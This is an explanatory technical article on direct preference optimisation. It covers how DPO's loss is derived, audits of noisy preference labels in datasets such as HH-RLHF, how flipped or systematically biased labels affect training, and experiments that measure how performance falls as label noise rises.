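# Label quality and fluency rewards in direct preference optimisation

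## What is direct preference optimisation, and who supplies its labels?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example contains a prompt and two answers, with the better one marked, and training raises the model's probability of giving the marked answer relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), until then the usual way to fit a chatbot to people's preferences. Those marks are DPO's only information about what makes one answer better than another, so it matters a great deal who makes them and how often they are wrong.

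Suppose somebody asks a model why winter is colder than summer. It might answer, "Because the Earth's axis is tilted. In winter your half of the planet leans away from the Sun, so sunlight arrives at a lower angle and the days are short." Or it might answer, "It comes down to the shape of our orbit. The Earth travels around the Sun in an ellipse, and over a year its distance from the Sun changes by some five million kilometres. Winter arrives as we drift towards the far end of that path, and summer returns as we swing back into the warmth." The first answer is plain and correct. The second is wrong, because the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, during the northern winter. But it reads better and contains a true figure, so a labeller in a hurry could easily pick it.

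### From a pair of answers to a loss

The winter question and its two answers form a preference pair, and the mark is the pair's label. The marked answer is called the chosen answer, and the other the rejected answer.

Developers usually do a round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before DPO. Pretraining leaves a model able to do little more than predict the next word of a text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book on this part of training, gives the example of a quiz question, which the model may follow with more quiz questions because one usually follows another in its training text. SFT trains the model to imitate example answers, so it learns to answer the question instead of continuing the text. But because SFT only imitates, a developer can add the tilt answer to the demonstrations but can't use the orbit answer as an example of what to avoid. Comparisons are also often easier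 to collect than expert demonstrations.

Turning comparisons into a training signal takes some model of how people choose. DPO normally uses the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests between pairs. It gives every answer a hidden score r, called its reward, and makes the chance of winning depend only on the gap between two scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

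When two answers have the same reward, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. So even labellers who agree perfectly on the rewards will sometimes pick the lower-scoring answer. Since only the gap matters, adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities.

Rafailov and colleagues start from the goal that RLHF already had. Call the model in training π, and write π(y) for its probability of giving answer y to some prompt. Developers want π to earn high rewards without straying far from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model as it stood after SFT, whose probabilities are ref(y). For each prompt, the thing to maximise is

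average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ ref)

with the average running over the answers that π itself produces. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y) / ref(y)) over those same answers, and it grows as π moves away from the reference model. Beta (β) sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because a reward learned from data is only reliable for text resembling that data, and because without it the model can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

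This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

The optimal policy π* multiplies each answer's reference probability by an exponential of its reward, then divides by Z so that the probabilities add up to one. Moving the KL term inside the average turns the objective into β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence in the second is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*, so π* maximises the objective.

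The smaller beta is, the more a given difference in reward shifts the model's answers. Suppose the reference model is three times as likely to give the orbit answer as the tilt answer, and the tilt answer's reward is higher by 1. With beta at 1, the odds of the tilt answer relative to the orbit answer rise by a factor of 2.7, and the orbit answer stays slightly ahead. With beta at 0.5, the factor is 7.4, and the tilt answer leads by about 2.5 to 1. With beta at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the model almost never gives the orbit answer.

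The trouble is Z, which is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. Nobody can afford to compute it. The trick in DPO is to run the formula backwards and express the reward through the model:

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / ref(y)) + β log Z

Now put this into Bradley-Terry. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share the same Z, and the subtraction removes it. What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can read off the two models, and training can fit π to the labels directly. For one pair, the DPO loss is

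loss = −log σ(m), with m = β log(π(chosen) / ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / ref(rejected))

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, call m the reward margin. It is the change in the chosen answer's log-probability relative to the reference model, minus the same change for the rejected answer, multiplied by beta. At the start of training, π and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the tilt answer and halves that of the orbit answer, then with beta at 0.5 the margin rises to 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.41.

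A positive margin only means that the model has moved toward the chosen answer. It may still be more likely to give the rejected answer if it favoured it strongly enough at the start. The loss also has no term for whether an answer is true. Swapping the label on the winter pair changes the sign of m, and the loss then rewards the model for the orbit answer.

### DPO beside reinforcement learning

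RLHF pursues the same objective in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, to the preference pairs by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), a loss of the same form. Then they run reinforcement learning, traditionally with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which the language model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, much as SFT trains on demonstrations, without a separate reward model or fresh answers. Rafailov and colleagues found that it matched or beat PPO on summarisation and single-turn dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Because the pairs are fixed, they may contain answers the model would no longer write. Online variants of DPO draw new pairs from the current model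 during training, and *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, places them halfway between ordinary DPO and reinforcement learning.

Recent model reports show that developers still use DPO, though seldom as the last or largest step. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, includes a DPO stage that pairs better completions with deliberately worse ones. Mistral AI's *Ministral 3* (2026) follows SFT with online DPO, in which the current model writes two answers to each prompt and a reward model ranks them. Its developers report significantly better alignment with human preferences than with ordinary DPO, and fewer answers that never end. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) includes a small DPO experiment on 2,000 maths and science tasks, which reduced the model's attempts to call tools it had not been given.

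Other developers don't use DPO. The reinforcement learning phase in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) goes from automatically checked tasks to software engineering and then RLHF, and has no DPO stage. JetBrains' *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes going straight from SFT to reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. *What Broke & Why* gives the standard order as pretraining, SFT, preference tuning and then reinforcement learning. That order seems about right for DPO today, as a middle stage that takes little compute and that some teams skip.

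### Who does the labelling

In the original recipe, the SFT model writes two answers and human labellers say which they prefer. In practice, many developers reuse public datasets. Of these, researchers have scrutinised HH-RLHF the most. The AI company Anthropic published it, with 160,800 training pairs of conversations that human raters compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. The labelling task varies between datasets. For MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 pairs, four annotators compared each pair and could call it a tie. For HelpSteer2, three to five annotators marked each answer out of five, and the preference is the difference between the marks.

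Users supply labels too, when a chat service shows them two answers and asks which is better. Labels can also come from a reward model, as in *Ministral 3*. A reward model can rank any number of pairs at almost no cost, but its errors carry over into the labels. Or a developer can prompt a general language model, known as an LLM judge, to compare or grade the answers. For example, the labels in UltraFeedback, a popular open dataset, come from GPT-4's ratings.

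Where a question has a checkable answer, a program can supply the label by comparing the final result with an answer key or running the code against tests. *Mellum2* uses such tasks for reinforcement learning to avoid training a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". The same checks can produce DPO pairs, with an attempt that passed as the chosen answer and one that failed as the rejected one. Most questions people ask chatbots can't be checked this way without extra work. For the winter question, somebody would first have to turn it into multiple choice or write a rule for recognising the right explanation in free text.

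### How often labels are in dispute

The noise rate of a dataset is the share of its labels that disagree with some standard taken as correct. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reviewed earlier studies and found rates of roughly 20 to 40%, the figure researchers usually repeat. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, human labels had noise rates of 19 to 37%, and AI judges had rates of 15 to 34%. Reward models ranged from about 21% on summaries of Reddit posts to nearly 37% on Meta's helpfulness and safety data. These figures describe early systems and mix several standards, but they don't show that human labels are clearly less noisy than machine labels.

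More recent audits look at the open datasets themselves. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, took pairs from HH-RLHF, matched each with the similar pair that most contradicted it, and asked a strong language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which label was wrong. They also had three smaller models pick the better answer in every test pair. *RLTHF* (2025) used a cheaper check, training a reward model on the human labels and then listing the pairs where it scored the rejected answer higher. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, ran an independent reward model over five open DPO datasets.

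| Labels | Standard | Share in dispute | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, random training pairs | One LLM arbitrator | 14.9% | Song and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF, random test pairs | One LLM arbitrator | 18.4% | Song and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF, all test pairs | Choices of three aligned models | about 37% | Song and colleagues |
| HH-RLHF | Reward model trained on the same labels | 25% | *RLTHF* |
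| Reddit TL;DR summaries | Reward model trained on the same labels | 20% | *RLTHF* |
| TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer | Independent reward model | 20 to 30% | Djuhera and colleagues |

The fifth dataset in the audit by Djuhera and colleagues contained programming answers and had fewer disputed labels. They suggest this is because syntax errors and missing features are easier to spot.

The rate for HH-RLHF ranges from 15% to 37% depending on the standard, although the labels come from the same collection. None of these standards is definitive. Song and colleagues gave the audited test pairs to two more arbitrators, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, and all three agreed on only 48% of them, mostly because some were stricter than others about calling a label wrong. Of the 191 test-set errors that Gemini had confirmed on its own, at least two arbitrators confirmed 118 and all three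 confirmed 38. The audit used no new human labels, and language models may share preferences, so even a unanimous verdict doesn't prove that a label is wrong. A fair guess is that a competent second judge would reject around a fifth of the labels in a typical open dataset, but the exact number is uncertain.

Much of the disagreement between annotators isn't error. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual judgements behind two datasets, before they were merged into one label per pair. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The researchers sorted samples of these pairs by cause, allowing several causes for each. Over 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt. For example, one prompt was about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and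 the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. It is hard to call either choice a mistake. Hallucinations and other outright faults in the answers played a part in 14% of the sampled MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) sensibly treats disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention or unclear instructions, which better procedure can fix, and as signal when the task calls on people's own beliefs and experience. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that some labels record no preference at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people asked for an opinion will often produce one on the spot and give a different one a few months later, and raters may do the same. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from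 a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of the prompts. The inconsistent raters had leaned in a particular direction, which carelessness alone would not produce.

### Random flips, near ties and systematic errors

A noise rate of 25% can describe three quite different datasets. One has random label error, the easiest kind to simulate. An annotator clicks the wrong button or has stopped reading, so labels flip at random, regardless of the answers' content. Im and Li model this by flipping every label with the same probability, ε, whether the pair compares the tilt answer with the orbit answer or a good essay with gibberish.

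Near ties also produce disputed labels. When two answers are about equally good, the label is close to a coin toss, and a second labeller will often contradict the first. Im and Li write the chance that the label favours the better answer as σ((r(better) − r(worse)) / ω), where a larger ω means vaguer judgement. With ω at 1, a reward gap of 0.2 gives the "wrong" label 45% of the time and a gap of 3 less than 5%. Setting ω to 1 gives the Bradley-Terry model, which DPO already assumes, so DPO's own assumptions predict some of what the audits count as noise. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, note that real preferences tend to be soft in this way, and if 60% of readers prefer one answer, a single label will contradict the majority 40% of the time without anyone making a mistake. The labelling form can make this worse. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*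 (2024) describes HH-RLHF pairs in which both answers were bad, but annotators had to pick one because they had no option to say so.

Systematic errors consistently go in the same direction. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferences for fluent wrong answers and for long answers among the common faults of preference data. Song and colleagues found likely examples of the first fault in HelpSteer2, where answers with top marks for helpfulness contained invented citations and wrong dates. They guess that raters rewarded good formatting and confident prose.

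Collecting more labels per pair helps when annotators make random errors, but makes the majority label less reliable when most of them favour the wrong answer. If each annotator has a 20% chance of mislabelling the winter pair by accident, a majority vote of five is wrong about 6% of the time. If instead 70% of annotators find the orbit answer more convincing, the majority of five is wrong 84% of the time, and adding annotators pushes that figure towards 100%.

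Preference data usually consists of one anonymous forced choice per annotator, which cannot show why annotators disagreed. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove this in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* for random noise, stable differences of taste and hidden ties. When the labels for a pair split evenly, the annotators might all have chosen at random, they might have been divided between two firm and opposite views, or they might all have called it a tie if given the option. Collecting more labels of this kind would not distinguish these cases.

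Two changes to the labelling would separate these cases. The first is to ask the same person twice. People with firm views tend to give the same answer both times, so they disagree with each other far more often than with themselves. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between those two rates is exactly half the variance in people's settled views. Random choosers and people forced to break a tie contradict themselves as often as they contradict others, so for them the gap is zero. The second change is to add a "no preference" button, which would distinguish those two groups. The support so far consists of mathematical results and simulations built to match them.

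Neither change would expose a systematic error. An annotator who always picks the more polished explanation gives the same label on Monday and Thursday, never presses the "no preference" button, and so seems dependable. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly note that raters who take "helpful" to mean "informative" pass every consistency test but measure something other than what the developer asked for. Discovering that the orbit answer is wrong requires a source outside the labels, such as an astronomy textbook or an answer key.

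## What does a wrong label do during training?

A flipped label reverses the training signal for that pair, but one flipped label among thousands of pairs may do no harm. Its effect depends on what the model has already learned, the other labels, and how long training runs.

### The weight on a flipped pair

Training changes the model's parameters in small steps. Each step goes against the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For a single pair, Rafailov and colleagues derive

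∇loss = −β · σ(−m) · [∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)]

where ∇ stands for the gradient and m is the reward margin. The bracket gives the direction of the step, towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) is a weight that scales the step. It starts at 0.5, when the margin is 0, and shrinks towards 0 as the margin grows, so pairs that the model already orders as labelled have little further effect. If the model orders a pair the other way, the weight rises towards 1. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

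Suppose training has already given the tilt answer a margin of 2 over the orbit answer. A correctly labelled copy of the winter pair has m = 2 and a weight of 0.12. A flipped copy has m = −2 and a weight of 0.88, so its gradient is about 7.4 times as large, and Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, point out that it is in the wrong direction. At a margin of 5, the ratio is 148. Liang and colleagues warn that DPO's weighting may amplify noise for this reason. The formula gives a high weight to any pair whose label contradicts the model, whether the model or the label is wrong.

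If 20 of 100 copies of the pair are flipped, then at a margin of 2 the 80 correct copies have a combined weight of 9.5 and the 20 flipped copies have 17.6. The flipped copies supply about two thirds of the total weight, so the margin shrinks until the two weights are equal, at log(80/20), or 1.39.

So the heavy weight on contradicting pairs also helps by stopping the model from becoming more certain than its labels justify. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly shows that a single DPO training step raises an answer's probability when the answer's true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance the current model implies.

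### What random flips do on average

Competent labellers don't always agree, so let p be the share of them who would prefer the tilt answer. If chance then flips each label with probability ε, the share of labels favouring the tilt answer becomes

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with unlimited labels, the margin that minimises the average DPO loss is the log-odds of the label, log(q / (1 − q)). If p is 0.9 and no labels are flipped, this margin is 2.20. If 20% of labels are flipped, q is 0.74 and the margin falls to 1.05.

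The table shows what happens to the winter pair as the flip rate rises. The last column uses a beta of 0.5 and the earlier assumption that the reference model is three times as likely to give the orbit answer as the tilt answer.

| Flip rate ε | Labels favouring the tilt answer | Ideal margin | Final odds, tilt to orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.20 | 27 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 82% | 1.52 | 6.9 to 1 |
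| 0.2 | 74% | 1.05 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.3 | 66% | 0.66 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 0.4 | 58% | 0.32 | 0.6 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0.3 to 1 |

Random label flips shrink the majority without reversing it as long as the flip rate ε is below 50%, because q − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2), where p and q are the probabilities that a label favours a given response before and after flipping. This is the main reason to expect DPO to tolerate a fair amount of random error.

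But a margin with the right sign can still be too small to change which answer is more likely. At a flip rate of 40%, the margin does not overcome the reference model's higher probability for the orbit answer, so the trained model still gives that answer more often. With beta at 0.1, the same margin would make the tilt answer about 8 times as likely as the orbit answer, but a small beta magnifies mistaken margins just as much.

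Flips also shrink the margin most for the clearest preferences. If 99% of labellers would pick the tilt answer, the ideal margin is 4.60, and flipping 20% of the labels cuts it to 1.35. For a 60% preference, the same flip rate cuts the margin only from 0.41 to 0.24. A factual error that almost every labeller catches therefore ends up with much the same labels as a question of taste on which 79% of people agree.

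Random flips also violate the Bradley-Terry model that DPO assumes. Under Bradley-Terry, margins add up. If answer A beats B by 2.2 and B beats C by 2.2, then A beats C by 4.4. Flipping 20% of the labels changes these margins to 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34, which no longer add up. Wills and colleagues prove that no set of rewards can reproduce such margins, so a larger model would not help. If the three comparisons are equally common, the best fit DPO can reach is 0.82, 0.82 and 1.64.

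The answers keep their order in that example, but they may not when the model is too restricted to represent the true rewards. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case with three answers, unlimited labels that follow Bradley-Terry exactly, and perfect optimisation. DPO can still learn the opposite of the desired behaviour, depending on how often each pair of answers appears in the data. The ideal margin is therefore useful for predicting how flipped labels affect one pair, but less reliable for a whole model.

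### Systematic errors and more data

If labellers pick the fluent but wrong orbit answer 60% of the time, the share favouring the tilt answer is 0.4, and the ideal margin is log(0.4/0.6), or −0.41. The model that fits these labels best has moved towards the wrong answer. In the example with beta at 0.5, the odds of the orbit answer grow from 3:1 to nearly 7:1.

As with majority votes, more labels only make the wrong estimate more precise. With 100 labels on the pair, the estimated margin has a standard error of about 0.20, so a sample might still favour the tilt answer by chance. With 10,000 labels, the standard error is 0.02 and the estimate stays close to −0.41. In practice nobody collects 10,000 labels for one question, but labellers who are misled by fluent errors will make the same mistake on many questions, and a model can learn the common pattern.

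For the same reason, a noise rate is a poor guide to harm unless one also knows where the errors fall. If 30% of the pairs in a dataset set a fluent wrong answer against a plain right one, and labellers get 60% of those pairs wrong but make no other mistakes, the overall noise rate is 18%. That is slightly lower than in a dataset where 20% of labels are flipped at random. But the ideal margin has the wrong sign on 30% of the pairs in the first dataset, because labellers are wrong more often than right on them, and on none in the second.

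Simulated errors of this kind can also make methods designed for noisy labels perform poorly. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) describes an experiment that flipped labels according to answer length, so that the data favoured shorter answers. At flip rates of 20% and above, a noise-aware loss called Dr. DPO did worse than plain DPO.

### How many pairs it takes to absorb random flips

A finite dataset can, by chance, contain enough flipped labels among similar prompts to hide the true preference. Im and Li calculate how much data is needed to guard against this for DPO and several related losses.

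In Im and Li's set-up, every answer is one of the same two tokens, such as "yes" and "no". The correct answer is one token for half the prompts and the other token for the rest. The model turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of d numbers, and a last layer turns the embedding into probabilities for the next token. Im and Li assume that the embeddings lie on a sphere in two clusters, one for each kind of prompt. Each cluster follows a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve wrapped onto a sphere. A parameter γ measures how tight each cluster is, and the angle between their centres is 2φ. The dataset has N pairs, and each label is flipped at random with probability ε. The margin favours "yes" for prompts on one side of a boundary and "no" for prompts on the other. Training stops early, before this boundary has turned much from its initial direction.

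The theorem is about the risk R, the share of new pairs on which the margin fails to favour the better answer. If the clusters are far enough apart and

ε ≤ 1/2 − C · ((2 + γ) / γ) · √(log N / N)

then, with probability at least 1 − 4/N − 8/(N²d²),

R ≤ c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

Here c is a constant, and C depends on γ, on the angle between the clusters, and on how far the boundary may turn. The flip rate does not appear in the bound on R, so the same near-zero bound holds with or without noise as long as ε stays below the threshold. Llama models of the size Im and Li tested have d = 4,096, so the exponent is about −273 when γ is 1. At a flip rate of exactly one half, the expected risk is 1/2, the same as guessing.

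More data raises the threshold towards 50%, and looser clusters lower it. According to Im and Li, the number of pairs N must grow at least as fast as 1 / (γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithms, where ε is the flip rate. By that formula, a flip rate of 20% requires about 2.8 times as many pairs as a flip rate of zero, and a flip rate of 40% requires 25 times as many. Halving γ quadruples the requirement.

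At the start of training, every margin is 0 and every weight is 0.5, so a flipped pair has the same weight as a correct one. The first steps move the last layer along the difference between the average embeddings of the two labelled groups. Random flips mix the groups, which multiplies that difference by 1 − 2ε, the factor from the flip arithmetic, but leaves its direction the same on average. Sampling error stays about the same size for a given number of pairs N and falls as 1/√N. Keeping the difference as large relative to sampling error as it was without flips therefore takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues derive the same factor in a different way, for a version of DPO that corrects its loss for a known flip rate.

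Taken literally, the theorem does not apply to any existing preference dataset. It formally requires cos φ to be below 1/5 and tan φ to be at most √(log N). The first condition puts the cluster centres more than 157 degrees apart, and together the two require N to exceed e²⁴, or about 26 billion pairs. HH-RLHF has 160,800. Real embeddings also seem to lie much closer together. For the better separated of two datasets that Im and Li examined, the reported distances imply an angle of roughly 8 degrees, assuming they measured distances and lengths on the same scale. The result makes more sense as a scaling law for how the amount of data needed grows with noise and overlap.

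That reading agrees with their experiments, in which DPO held up better against random flips when the two groups of embeddings were further apart. The separation depends on the model as well as the data. For statements expressing a desire to remove safety precautions, the distance between group averages was 3.3 in Llama-3.2-3B, 5.1 in Llama-3.1-8B and 7.2 in the instruction-tuned version of the 8B model. The same noisy labels may therefore do less harm to a model that already separates the two groups well.

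The theorem leaves out much that matters for chatbots. It covers random flips and uncertain judgements, and Im and Li expect it to hold when the flip probability varies between pairs, with ε as the average. But it cannot represent a preference for fluent answers, because every pair offers the same two tokens. The proof also assumes that only the last layer is trained, on fixed embeddings, though some of the experiments update the whole model. R depends only on the sign of the margin, so the 40% row of the table would count as a success even though the model there still prefers the orbit answer.

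### Overfitting to single votes

Training usually runs past the early phase that the theorem describes, and many preference datasets keep only one label for each pair. Suppose 80% of labellers would prefer the tilt answer. The ideal margin is then 1.39, but a single label looks the same as unanimous agreement.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) explains what happens when a pair of answers has only one vote. The observed preference is 100%, so the margin that fits it best is infinite. The loss is 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, but it never reaches zero, so widening the margin always reduces it. If nothing else intervenes, training drives the rejected answer's probability to zero. Raising beta does not change that end point, because beta only determines how far the model must move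 to produce a given margin, and no finite movement produces an infinite one. The penalty for leaving the reference model therefore becomes ineffective. When the single vote is a mistake, training drives the correct answer's probability towards zero.

Similar pairs with correct labels normally limit the effect of a wrong one. If there are hundreds of them, a model can't easily learn the flipped pair without memorising it as an exception. Large models have the capacity to do so, and the gradient weights make it more likely. Once the model has learned the general pattern, correctly labelled pairs have weights near 0 and flipped pairs have weights near 1, so much of the remaining improvement in the training loss comes from fitting the mistakes.

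Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF suffers less from this problem in practice because its separate reward model underfits. The rewards stay finite even where the labels are unanimous, so the KL penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO lacks this accidental protection. They support their argument with mathematics and small artificial examples, but no language models, so they give better evidence that the danger exists than of how large it is. They mention stopping training early as a partial remedy and propose a different loss, IPO, which gives the margin a finite target.

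### When both answers lose probability

Even a correct label can make the right answer less likely, because the margin grows whenever the rejected answer's probability falls proportionally more than the chosen one's. Suppose a model gives the chosen tilt answer 30% of the time and the rejected orbit answer 10%, and training cuts these to 11% and 0.5%. With beta at 0.5, the margin rises from 0 to 1 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31. The share of all other answers grows from 60% to about 88%, and the loss doesn't depend on whether those answers are any good.

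Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both answers towards zero. Earlier work attributed it to limited model capacity or the complications of training on many long answers. To test these explanations, Razin and colleagues ran DPO on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", became more likely to answer "Maybe", "No" or "Never". In other cases the change was harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but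 the tokens that gained were other spellings of "Yes".

Razin and colleagues' explanation starts from the subtraction in the gradient. A model stores a vector for each token, and the DPO step raises the probability of tokens whose vectors point in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected one's. If the chosen token is "No" and the rejected one is "Never", the subtraction removes the meaning they share, and the remainder may point towards something quite different from "No". For longer answers, they derive a similarity score from the model's internal embeddings of the two texts. They then trained three models on subsets of 512 pairs, grouped by this score. The chosen answers' probability fell further when the pairs were more similar, and rose for the least similar pairs.

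Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct generate two answers to each of a set of unsafe prompts and labelled refusals as better than compliance. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rate for Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. In over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so training mostly raised the probability of one refusal relative to another, and some of the probability went to harmful answers. The researchers used a reward model to rank the two refusals, but ranking them at random gave similar results, so bad labels are an unlikely explanation. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the drop in refusals.

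It is less clear how often this causes trouble outside such tests. DPO improves general instruction following, and Razin and colleagues take this as a sign that displacement is often benign there. Later studies mostly track the probabilities in small models. In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the log-probability of chosen answers in a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model rose slowly and then declined, while that of rejected answers fell throughout. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that both probabilities can fall in Pythia-410M trained on HH-RLHF, as probability concentrates on outputs the model was already confident about. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives a worked example of a different mechanism, in which DPO wrongly extrapolates high rewards to answers missing from the data and shifts probability to them from answers in the data.

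A mislabelled pair may do more damage by suppressing the right answer, which is now labelled as rejected, than by promoting the wrong one. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected answer's term can dominate training, because the logarithm magnifies changes at low probabilities. DPO could therefore push the probability of the correct tilt answer towards zero without making the orbit answer any more likely, and the model could end up giving some third explanation of winter.

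Contradictory labels make displacement worse. Razin and colleagues prove that a chosen answer loses more probability if it also appears as the rejected answer to other prompts. Stock replies such as "Yes" or a standard refusal are the most likely to appear as both chosen and rejected answers, and every flipped label on one of them adds a contradiction. A developer who tracks only the reward margin, or the share of pairs with a positive margin, could miss the problem because both can improve while the chosen answers become less likely. Tracking the log-probability of the chosen answers would reveal the fall, but the developer would still have to read the model's outputs to find out what has replaced them.

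## How much does performance fall as labels get worse?

Nobody knows exactly which labels in a real preference dataset are wrong, so the harm they do is hard to measure directly. Most experiments instead start with labels assumed to be correct, corrupt a known share of them, and train a model on the result with DPO.

### An early curve from a small model

Gao and colleagues did this for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in conversations from HH-RLHF. For each task, they fine-tuned T5-Large, a Google model with 770 million parameters, used it to generate eight answers to every prompt, and grouped the answers at random into four pairs. They also trained a "gold" reward model with 11 billion parameters on the human preferences for the task, and treated the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as the better one.

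The researchers then corrupted the labels in three ways. The first method flipped each label with a fixed probability. The second sampled each label from a Bradley-Terry model, so near ties flipped most often, and used a temperature setting to make labels less predictable. The third added random error to each answer's score before comparing the scores, to imitate an imperfect reward model. The researchers tuned each method to give noise rates from 5% to 50%, ran DPO with beta at 0.5, and repeated each run five to ten times. They measured the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the gold reward model scored the DPO model's answer above the SFT model's. A win rate of 50% means that DPO did not improve on the SFT model.

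Adding ten percentage points of label noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. DPO still improved on the SFT model when 45% of the labels were wrong. At 50%, where the labels are random, the win rate fell below one half, so training made the model worse.

Performance falls in this pattern because randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies the signal by 1 − 2ε. Raising the noise from 0% to 10% removes a fifth of the signal, while raising it from 40% to 50% removes all that is left. Cutting a dataset's noise from 20% to 10% should therefore bring a modest gain, and the same ten-point cut from 45% should bring a large one.

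At a given noise rate, the kind of noise made no significant difference. This is a little surprising, because two of the three methods put most of their errors on near ties, where an error should reduce performance less than it would on a clear case. The methods converge at high noise rates, since a high enough temperature makes every label equally likely to be right or wrong. More importantly, none of the three favoured any kind of answer. The random errors in the scores were as likely to help a short answer as a long one, or a true answer as a false one. The result is therefore only weak evidence about the effect of labellers who prefer polish to accuracy.

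Some label noise arises even when the labeller makes no mistakes. Interpolating between the temperatures that Gao and colleagues report suggests that a labeller who followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly would disagree with the gold reward model on about 21% of the summary pairs and 29% of the conversation pairs. Pairs of samples from one small model are often close in quality, especially the conversation pairs.

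The main weakness of the experiment is that the same reward model supplied the labels and graded the results. If it gave high scores to confident nonsense, the DPO model would have learned to produce confident nonsense and scored well for it. The curve therefore shows how well DPO recovers the reward model's preferences from corrupted labels, whether or not those preferences are good.

### Flips on top of existing errors

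Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) used human labels instead. Their paper, *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, introduces the noise-aware loss Dr. DPO but also reports results for plain DPO. They randomly swapped between 0% and 40% of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained the open model Pythia-2.8B on the data. Preference accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the model gave the human-preferred response a higher reward, fell from 63.6% with no labels swapped to 55.2% with 40% swapped.

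This gentle-looking decline starts from a dataset that is already noisy. If 25% of the original labels were wrong (the middle of the audited range), some swaps would correct mistakes, so swapping 40% of the labels would bring the total error rate to 45%. The test labels would be wrong at the same rate, so a model that was always right would score only 75%. If the test errors are random and a is the model's accuracy against correct labels, its measured accuracy is 0.75a + 0.25(1 − a), which can be solved for a.

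| Labels swapped | Measured accuracy | Total noise, if 25% were already wrong | Implied accuracy against correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.6% | 25% | 77% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 30% | 75% |
| 20% | 61.3% | 35% | 73% |
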